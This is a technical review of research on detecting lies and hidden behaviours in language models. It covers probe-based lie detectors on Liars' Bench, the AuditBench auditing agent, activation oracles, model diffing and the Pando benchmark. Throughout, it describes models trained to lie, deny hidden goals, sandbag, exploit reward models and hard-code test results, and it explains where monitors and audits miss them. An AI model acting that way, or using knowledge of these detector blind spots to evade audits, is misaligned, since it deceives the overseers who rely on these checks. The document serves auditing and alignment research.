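Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench in 2025 to test lie detectors on many kinds of lie. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Lies* that it contains 72,863 lies and honest answers written by four open-weight models. The benchmark counts a model's statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, and takes the model's belief to be what it consistently says when it has no reason to lie.

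The table's descriptions draw on Al Zami and colleagues, on *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), and on *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026).

| Dataset | What the model does when it lies |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Follows an instruction to deceive and gets a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right |
| Convincing game | Claims the opposite of its usual self-description, for example that it is human |
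| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a different answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question than it picks in neutral conditions |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown that it knows |
| Insider trading | Conceals insider trading |
| Gender secret | Denies knowing the user's gender, after fine-tuning that taught it the gender |
| Soft trigger | Answers falsely when a trigger appears, again after fine-tuning |

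Detectors trained on one kind of misbehaviour often fail on another. Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on lies from outside the benchmark, including 1,000 examples from the DolusChat dataset, and tested it on four of these datasets with Mistral-Small-3.1. For comparison, they trained another probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The table gives AUROC at 20% and 66% of the model's depth.

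| Dataset | Trained on other lies, 20% | Trained on other lies, 66% | Trained on the same dataset, 20% | Trained on the same dataset, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Activations differ between lies and honest answers in all four datasets, but the direction of the difference varies across datasets. On denied knowledge, the transferred probe gets almost every answer wrong. More flexible probes helped in only a few cases, and SAE features did about as well as raw activations. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best option.

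Natarajan and colleagues found a similar problem with Gemma-2 9B. They trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token positions. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the scores, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. On ten deception datasets, the standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721.

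Picking the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is too optimistic because the team picked each probe by its score on the test data. They also tried 16 artificial datasets with a known type of deception, such as bluffing or forgery. A probe trained for that type beat the standard one on 12 of them. Matching the probe to the type of deception seems to help, but it requires knowing the type in advance.

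### Why detectors fail to transfer

One reason is that a detector can learn the wording of lies. In the knowledge-report dataset, 125 of the 139 lies by Llama-3.3-70B are denials of knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues point out that checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations. One of their detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.910 on this dataset, even though it flagged 95% of the honest denials as well as 88% of the lies. It scored well only because so few of the honest answers, 135 of 2,000, were denials. The near-perfect scores of probes trained and tested on this dataset may partly have the same cause.

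Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded exactly the same: "I do not know the answer." Their three main persona-based detectors scored between 0.71 and 0.72, no better than the best random directions, which reached 0.733. A direction that contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer scored 0.793. This direction also worked on Mistral, but it barely worked on Qwen2.5-72B and did not work on Gemma-3, where only 34 lies were available.

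Probes can also track obedience instead of honesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets. They then compared "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. In their main results, all but one of the earlier probes tended to score the false answer as more honest, and the exception tended to give inverted results elsewhere.

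This may explain an odd case from Natarajan and colleagues, in which the standard probe flagged a model's truthful answer as deceptive. The model was playing a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company.

Better training data fixed much of this. Von Klinski and colleagues started with a probe trained on simple facts, then added a third topic and questions where obeying the prompt means answering wrongly to its training data. The AUROC on the bracket test rose from 0.105 to 1.000, as expected, since the new data was designed for this purpose. On a harder test, where true and false answers follow the same role-play prompt, such as one for a conspiracy theorist, it rose from 0.885 to 0.976. Other confusions surely remain. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the paper's tests for such confusions but scored 0.171 on the role-play test.

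### When a false statement is a lie

A detector can also score poorly because the labels are wrong. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to say the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. It may instead have come to believe the new claim or learned the words as a reflex. If the model lacks the contrary belief in 40 of 100 supposed lies, a perfect detector will flag the other 60 and appear to miss 40.

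Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One check was to give the models tasks that depend on the belief but don't mention it. For example, translating "I went to the bakery" into French requires knowing the speaker's gender. The male gender-secret model from Liars' Bench assumed the user was male in 49% of such tests. Cooney and colleagues also trained new models, which used the intended gender in 60% of cases on average with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen 3.6.

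They also kept only the lies in which the model's written reasoning stated the hidden belief. This makes the labels more credible, but it excludes lies that don't show in the reasoning. Stating the belief also doesn't prove that the model was lying, because the training examples included such reasoning and the model may just be imitating it.

Researchers also disagree about which of a model's beliefs a statement must contradict to count as a lie. If a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat, von Klinski and colleagues call it a lie because the default assistant would say otherwise. Cooney and colleagues require the model to hold the contrary belief in the context where it speaks, so a model that fully adopts the role isn't lying. A probe that doesn't flag that model's claim is wrong under the first definition and right under the second. The first definition is more useful for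 protecting users from false claims, while the second is closer to what people mean by lying.

### Why *Did you lie?* and *Telling FIBS* disagree

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behaviour, such as fabricating citations about AI safety, and deny it. The standard deception probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 when prompts told the original models to lie, but 0.52 on the trained models. The accuracy of a probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

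In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results on seven of the same types of model and one of their own. Their best-known probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender-secret models, and 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at maths.

| | Cooney and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
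| Evidence of a lie | The written reasoning reveals the belief | The same, plus a judge that knows the hidden goal |
| Training data for the probes | Simple facts, or questions about cities | 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources |
| Activations used | One layer | Six layers and many tokens |
| Median AUROC | 0.75 for both probes | 0.91 |

Part of the gap comes from comparing different measures. The second probe's 0.65 is a balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold, and its AUROC was 0.75. Comparing AUROCs shrinks the gap from about 0.26 to about 0.16, though the two medians cover slightly different sets of models. The definition of a lie can't explain much of the gap, because both teams look for statements the model believes to be false and check that belief in a similar way. The base models also overlap.

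The larger and more varied training data is a likely reason for the rest. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that more data kept improving their probes on SHADE-Arena, where AI agents secretly carry out a side task. But they also used larger probes and compared the activations for "Yes" and "No" replies to a follow-up question. On the models with hidden goals, the relative probability the model assigned to those two replies did about as well (0.913) without probe training. The data may therefore matter less here than the follow-up question.

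Whether some of the remaining failures count as missed lies depends on the definition of lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny it, but to behave normally with free users. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users, with about 2% false alarms in each case. They suggest that the persona for free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal. The denials to free users would still be lies under a definition that counts beliefs the model holds in any context.

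They say something similar about the maths model, and the AUROC did rise from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. Yet Cooney and colleagues found that, on 94% of new maths questions, their maths models reasoned about underperforming. Perhaps the belief is active when the model does maths and inactive when someone asks about it. That is plausible, but it needs evidence independent of the probe, because otherwise any lie the probe missed could be relabelled as an honest answer.

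Differences between models explain more of the variation in results when studies use very different models. Cooney and colleagues found that all four of their detectors tended to do better on more capable models when prompts told the model to lie, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 across 31 models. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did far worse on the smallest model in each family. Some of the low scores from Gemma-2 9B may therefore be due to the model. But detectors don't always work better on larger models. The main persona-based detector of Al Zami and colleagues worked on three models and failed on Qwen2.5-72B, the largest of the four.

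Natural failures are the most relevant test for a failure profile. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on one such failure, using 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat official falsehoods. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. A judge model labelled answers as truthful or false, and the test excluded answers between fully truthful and maximally deceptive, so ordinary half-truths would probably be harder to detect.

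### False alarms when lies are rare

Test sets usually contain many lies, while in ordinary use lies may be rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 90% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers. Among 100,000 answers there are 100 lies, of which it flags 90, and 99,900 honest answers, of which it flags 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are right. In general, with a share p of lies, recall r and false-alarm rate f:

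share of flags that are right = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

This is still useful for choosing which answers to review, since a reviewer would find one lie in about 12 flagged answers, compared with one in 1,000 answers overall. It would be a bad basis for blocking answers automatically. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Current detectors may do worse than the example. Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold for six detectors so that each flagged 1% of a dataset's honest answers, and none caught more than 47% of the lies on average. With 47% recall, about 4.5% of the flags in the example would be correct. Recall can be low even when AUROC is high. On denied knowledge, one probe had an AUROC of 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies at the usual Alpaca threshold.

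The 1% false-alarm rate also applies only to answers like those used to set the threshold. Suppose 2% of honest answers in real use deny knowing something, and the detector flags 95% of those and 1% of other honest answers. The overall false-alarm rate would be about 2.9%, and only 3% of flags would be correct. Running the same detector again wouldn't help, because it would flag the same honest denials.

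Rare lies are also hard to count. In the first example, someone who knows both rates can recover the true share of lies from the share of flagged answers:

p = (share flagged − f) / (r − f) = (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001

But if the real false-alarm rate is 1.1% and the researcher assumes 1%, the same calculation gives 0.0021, more than twice the true value. A failure profile that reports how often a model lies therefore needs a very precise false-alarm rate, measured on honest answers from the setting it describes.

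## Searching a model for a hidden behaviour

A lie detector only helps an auditor who already suspects that the model is lying. Often nobody knows what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. The auditor then has to think of the right hypothesis as well as test it, and many tools stop helping at that point.

### From an auditing game to AuditBench

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up this search as a game. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found its hidden objective. In another game that year, Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately did badly on capability tests, and auditors with only black-box access couldn't identify these models.

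Such games are hard to repeat, because anyone who has learned the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays an assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary answers, while others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, one favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one responds to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results and presenting this as a solution.

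The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

At this stage, many of the models admitted what they did. According to the benchmark's first announcement, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate conversations in which a rewritten answer replaces the confession. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also uses the original confessions, as examples of what to avoid, and suppresses confessions more strongly. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing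 confession gives 56 models.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5. In every set-up it can chat with the model being tested and set that model's system prompt, and in most it also gets one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. The investigator ran 16 times on each model with each of 13 set-ups, for 11,648 runs in all.

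This scoring is generous, since an agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Every model also has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. An agent that succeeds in 58% of runs may still be wrong in most of its reports.

### What the tools added

| What the agent had besides chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
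|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Plain versions of these three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without any chat format. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces the first words of its answer. The agent writes each input itself in the plain versions, while in the *scaffolded* versions an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and the agent gets all the results.

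Scaffolded text completion is the best tool because it does so well on the document-trained models. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those trained not to confess using SFT and 82.6% on those trained using KTO, so its average on transcript-trained models must be only about 31%. A model that learned its behaviour from documents will apparently write similar documents when given text to complete, but an auditor can't count on that if the failure arose in some other way.

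White-box tools helped on one group of models, the document-trained models with SFT, where the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% over five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On transcript-trained models with SFT, the average was within a point of chat alone. With KTO, it was 3.5 points lower than chat alone on document-trained models and 3.8 points lower on transcript-trained ones. Over all 56 models, these gains and losses nearly cancel. The combination of transcript training and KTO was hardest for every kind of tool. Nine of the 12 tools lowered the agent's success rate there, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

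These figures come from the latest version of the paper and differ from those in the first announcement. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some KTO models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's reply. This happened because, on average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments.

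### How the white-box tools work

The investigator had access to the model's internals in five ways, two of which are forms of steering:

- **Honesty steering** uses a direction from layer 40 that contrasts an honest answer with a dishonest one. The agent sees the steered and the normal answer side by side.
- **Prefill steering** works the same way, but its direction contrasts answers that begin with the start of a confession and answers that begin with something like "I'd be happy to help with that."
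- **SAE features** come from layer 50 while the model reads 50 generic questions. The tool takes the 50 most active features at each token, drops those about mere syntax and keeps only tokens whose features share a theme.
- **The logit lens** treats the activation at layer 50 as if it came from the last layer and converts it into scores for the next token. The tool keeps positions where these scores differ strongly from the model's final ones, since they may reveal words the model considered but didn't produce.
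- **An activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The tool queries it five times at each token.

Prefill steering and activation oracles did best. On document-trained models with SFT, each beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours.

Oracles differ from the other tools because the auditor can ask them anything in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens into the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation under study, v, to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

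h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle is trained on about a million examples, in which it answers questions about system prompts, classifies texts and predicts the words before or after the ones whose activations it receives. Its training includes no activations from fine-tuned models, yet it can extract some of the information that fine-tuning adds to them. On models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method.

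A correct answer doesn't prove that the oracle found anything hidden, because it may have reconstructed the surrounding text from the activations and answered from that, as any reader of the text could. Oracles also give vague answers and invent details. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced both faults by using better training questions and activations from several layers, but their oracles still frequently invent details.

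One simple remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten responses agree. In a test with secret words, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept answers for only 19.4% of the items. Out of 1,000 items, the auditor would get about 183 correct answers instead of 466. Filtering is worthwhile when false leads take a lot of work to rule out, but an auditor who can check each lead with a few questions may prefer the unfiltered answers.

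### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator agent. They showed each tool's output to a judge that knew the planted behaviour and asked whether the output would point an auditor towards that behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but still didn't help the agent. The paper calls this the *tool-to-agent gap* and gives three explanations.

Agents often underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. With prefilling, agents tended to force openings that the model would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolding helps because it takes the work of using the tool away from the agent.

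Poor leads also distract agents from better ones. Honesty steering made models claim faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Petri's default scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They succeeded more often on the model that defers to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone), but less often on the model that cares strongly about animal welfare (37 runs, compared with 60).

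Finally, an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. On the model that hard-codes test results, the SAE tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was close to the planted behaviour, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding.

SAE features worked much better on another model, which is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. On the document-trained version with SFT, the agent found this bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAE features. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. Other tools did even better, with the agent succeeding in 14 runs using activation oracles and in 15 each using scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

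The two cases probably differ in how much knowing the topic helps. Anyone who asks the second model about AI laws has a good chance of seeing its bias. Asking the first model about programming isn't enough, because it hard-codes answers only when the problem is impossible, and the feature's name doesn't suggest trying an impossible problem. SAE features and oracle answers often indicate a topic, so they should help most with behaviours that can be triggered just by raising that topic.

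The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025 and may also account for part of the gap. Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. Until someone repeats the benchmark with a stronger agent, it is hard to say how much of the white-box tools' poor performance is due to the tools themselves.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed, which is called *model diffing*. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts and computed the average difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

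δⱼ = average of (h_after,ⱼ − h_before,ⱼ)

They interpreted δ using Patchscope and steering. Patchscope, a relative of the logit lens, inserts δ into a prompt that gets the model to name a matching word. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When steered with δ, the same model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with advice to triple the risk.

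Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top words were relevant to the training topic, even though none of the web texts had been chosen for their connection to it.

An agent based on GPT-5 was then given these results and tested on 33 fine-tuned models. With five questions to the models, it identified at least the broad training topic for 91% of them. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Both agents did worse at identifying details, with the first getting a grade of at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models and the second on 1%.

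This looks far better than the white-box results on AuditBench, but the tasks differ. Minder and colleagues gave their agent the original model, and the agent could earn a grade of 2 just by naming the topic. An agent that reported only "something about programming" would fail on AuditBench.

The traces also seem to come from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its training error by representing cakes on every input. When Minder and colleagues removed the δ direction's effect, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces so much that no agent averaged a grade above 2. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left faint traces or none.

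Model diffing can compare two models using only their answers, without access to their activations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that do this, using both models' answers to the same 1,000 user prompts. In one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, then groups and summarises them. In the other, a separate model with an SAE processes the answers, and the method reports features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

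The simple method and the SAE method predicted differences on new prompts about equally well, but the simple method described them more usefully. When comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simple method detected more tables in the newer version's answers, while the SAE method detected more pipe and hyphen characters. Kempf and colleagues counted the tables and found that the share of answers containing one rose from 0.7% in the older version to 13.9% in the newer one.

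Neither method compares the models' own activations, so this result is not evidence against Minder and colleagues' method. It does suggest that an SAE adds little when it is applied only to the answers. Both methods also missed a planted assumption that the user is female, because it hardly ever showed in the model's answers to these prompts. The differences they found instead, shorter and poorer answers, were real side effects of the fine-tuning.

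### Planted behaviours and natural ones

If faint traces are normal after broad training, then a tool's success on narrowly trained models is weak evidence that it can find natural failures. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless behaviours in models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each behaviour, they used seven training methods and adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often. If a tool then finds the behaviour more easily in one model than in another, the difference is unlikely to come from how often the models show it.

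The most realistic method altered part of the original training data of OLMo, an open model, so that the model learned the behaviour along with everything else it learned at that stage. Models trained this way were often harder to interpret than models fine-tuned after their original training. Models that learned a behaviour by imitating another model's answers were generally harder still. Otherwise, which training method made a behaviour easiest to find depended on the behaviour, the model and the tool.

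Fine-tuning can also make a behaviour harder to read by damaging the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) checked whether planted models keep their general knowledge, chat quality and natural style of reasoning. Across 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). The pattern was similar in models from Pando, a benchmark that also controls how models explain their decisions.

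The two studies look at different effects, which is why they seem to disagree about whether realistic models are harder to interpret. Narrow training leaves a strong trace on every input, which makes a behaviour easier to find. It can also disrupt the model's other representations, which makes some tools work worse. More realistic training reduces both effects, so it can make a model either harder or easier to interpret.

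Wang and colleagues also built models with flaws that a medical system might plausibly acquire. Some tend to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, some recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, and others recommend low doses for Asian patients. An agent audited 163 versions after seeing ten biased answers from each, which gave it an easier start than on AuditBench. It found the racial bias most reliably and the age bias least. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering made it less successful at finding the age bias. Models closer to the original weren't consistently easier or harder to audit. Among models with the racial bias, those with better medical accuracy tended to show more relevant words in an improved logit lens, but among models with the gender bias, those with better chat quality tended to show fewer.

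There is some disagreement about how to make planted models more realistic. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in unrelated data. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is a particular need, because their models picked up its style and began to reason in bullet points. They prefer to average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_fine-tuned

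In one model with the age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias as frequent as before, and the model regained some of its medical accuracy and natural reasoning. This fix is attractive because it needs no further training. At q = 0.6, however, the bias fell below the level the study required.

AuditBench has the same problem with realism. Its models are narrow fine-tunes, which Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge may make them easier to audit. They checked three of the retrained models for damage and found that these kept 95.4% of the original's ability to follow instructions but sometimes invented facts about themselves or drifted off topic. The benchmark can also underrate an agent, because it gives no credit for finding a real flaw that Llama had all along.

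Methods that rely on traces of narrow training, such as activation differences, are therefore probably better at finding planted behaviours than natural ones. This is less clear for other methods, because developers don't usually train a model to deny its natural flaws, so some of those may come out in ordinary conversation. All of these studies compare one way of planting a behaviour with another, because nobody has a complete list of a model's natural failures to score an audit against.

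### Training a model to report its own behaviour

The early confessions on AuditBench suggest another approach, which is to make the model describe what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made nearly 600 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter, a small addition to the weights, that makes every version describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach this adapter to a new model fine-tuned from the same base.

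The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. Both figures apparently predate the correction of the KTO models, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

On a replica of the model from the 2025 auditing game, the adapter brought out 16 of 52 planted behaviours, compared with two without it. It never brought out the objective that connects them, which three of the human teams had found. A failure profile based on these results would include a useful list of behaviours but not their common cause.

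False reports are the main weakness. When a model has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training, the adapter tends to make it report one of them anyway. In a test on two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of answers described something like underperformance, but so did 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models without that behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues also tested behaviours that were already in the model before the adapter's training, which is closer to the case of a natural flaw. Correct reports of two such behaviours fell from 22–26% of answers to 8–10%.

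In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) train a separate adapter for each model they audit. They compute a direction by subtracting the model's activations on neutral prompts from its activations on its fine-tuning data. They then train the adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. A second part of the training objective stops the model from performing the behaviour when it should describe it, for example by answering in French when it should report that it switches to French.

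They tested seven hidden behaviours and one control in versions of Qwen3-14B, asking 100 questions five times each. On average, at least one of the five answers was correct for 66% of the questions, compared with 39% for introspection adapters. The share of answers that described a wrong behaviour fell from 59% to 29%, so an auditor would get fewer false leads, though still many.

This method needs the fine-tuning data, which an auditor who has it could read directly, so the reports are most valuable when the model has learned something broader than its examples show. One model was trained only to give wrong answers to trivia questions, but it then gave false answers more widely. A judge model classed 420 of its 500 self-reports as describing this general tendency. The true number is probably much lower, because across the three settings of this kind, independent raters accepted only about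 30% of the reports that the judge had classed as general.

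## Checking that internal access adds to questioning the model

On AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the best black-box tools beat all the white-box ones. A white-box tool can look useful when a study compares it with a weak baseline, even when the auditor might have got the same information by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *elicitation confounder*.

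In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret. The trained models mostly refused to answer direct questions, but logit lens tokens and SAE features from their activations still helped the guesser in two of the three settings, so the activations did contain the secret. However, the guesser didn't need the activations in those two settings. It succeeded more than 90% of the time when the trained model had to continue an answer beginning with words like "My secret is:".

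### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on how much a white-box tool can help. Suppose an auditor wants to predict a model's answer Y, yes or no, to a new input X. The auditor has a record D of earlier questions and answers, an explanation V from the model, and the output W of a white-box tool. Then:

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses the listed information. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. It is measured here in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

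The best predictor always picks the likelier answer. If the tool's output changes the probability of "yes" from 60% to 70%, the predictor's expected accuracy rises by ten points, so the total gain can't exceed the average change in probability. By Pinsker's inequality, that average change is at most the square root of half the information the tool's output provides.

If a tool only repeats what the answers and explanations already show, I is zero and the best predictor gains nothing. A gain of five points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of new information. The bound is an upper limit on the gain for an ideal predictor. A real agent may benefit from a tool that restates known facts more clearly, or do worse because the tool's output is distracting, so measuring a tool's effect on real agents requires an experiment.

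### How Pando works

Pando controls what an auditor can learn by asking. It consists of 720 fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2 2B, each of which makes yes-or-no decisions about cars, films or policy violations. Zhong and colleagues built and tested them in four steps:

1. They drew a random decision tree for each model. Every input has ten named fields, and the tree uses between one and four of them.
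2. They trained the model on 100,000 examples and kept it only if it followed its rule more than 95% of the time. A third of the models also learned to explain the true rule, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third learned only to answer.
3. They gave an agent ten random inputs with the model's decisions. Most agents also got the output of one tool on the same ten inputs.
4. GPT-5.1 wrote down a rule based on this information, and GPT-4.1 used the rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs.

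In the policy scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. In the paper's simplified example, it violates the policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. On one input that meets these conditions, a model that gives a false explanation says it answered yes because the user is unauthorised, the request's complexity is above 80 and the user's trust score is below 50. All three statements are true of that input, so this case alone can't refute the explanation. An auditor who believed the explanation would expect the model to follow the policy with a trusted, authorised user. But the model would also violate the policy for that user if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70.

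To test how much questioning the model can achieve, one agent gets prefilled explanations. The model has to continue from its own decision, written as "yes, because" or "no, because", and the agent reads the next ten tokens.

### Relevance patching as an auditing tool

The most successful white-box tool in Pando is relevance patching, or RelP. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) introduced it as a fast approximation to activation patching. Like edge attribution patching, it takes the difference between an activation's values on two prompts and multiplies it by a coefficient. Edge attribution patching uses the gradient, which can be very noisy in deep models. RelP instead computes its coefficient by passing the output backwards through the network while treating some quantities as constants, such as the attention weights and the scaling in each normalisation step.

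On the name task, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimated effects of MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large with the exact effects from patching. The correlation was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP, which needs no more runs of the model than attribution patching.

Pando's version needs no second prompt. It runs the modified backward pass down to the input tokens and adds up the scores for each field. On one input to a model that recommends only used cars, RelP gave the car's condition, the correct field, a score of 7.85, only slightly above its price at 6.82. The car's colour scored 0.91.

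### What the tools added

The table shows the percentage of held-out decisions that each agent predicted correctly. Every agent saw the ten example decisions.

| What the agent had besides the examples | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Prefilled explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
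| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Questioning the model worked better than any white-box tool when its explanations were faithful, but slightly worse than using the examples alone when they were misleading. RelP raised accuracy by 3.7 to 6.4 points. The logit lens and SAE features never added more than half a point, and circuit tracing lowered accuracy in two of the three settings.

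The averages have a margin of error of about two points, but the differences between agents probably have a smaller one because all the agents worked with the same models and examples.

RelP's advantage also depends on how well the agent uses the examples. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that generates many decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and combines their votes. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three settings without any internal access, so it almost matched RelP when the explanations were misleading. The program has an unfair advantage because it was written with the knowledge that the rule is a decision tree. Even so, GPT-5.1 evidently failed to use some of the information in the examples, and RelP may have partly made up for that.

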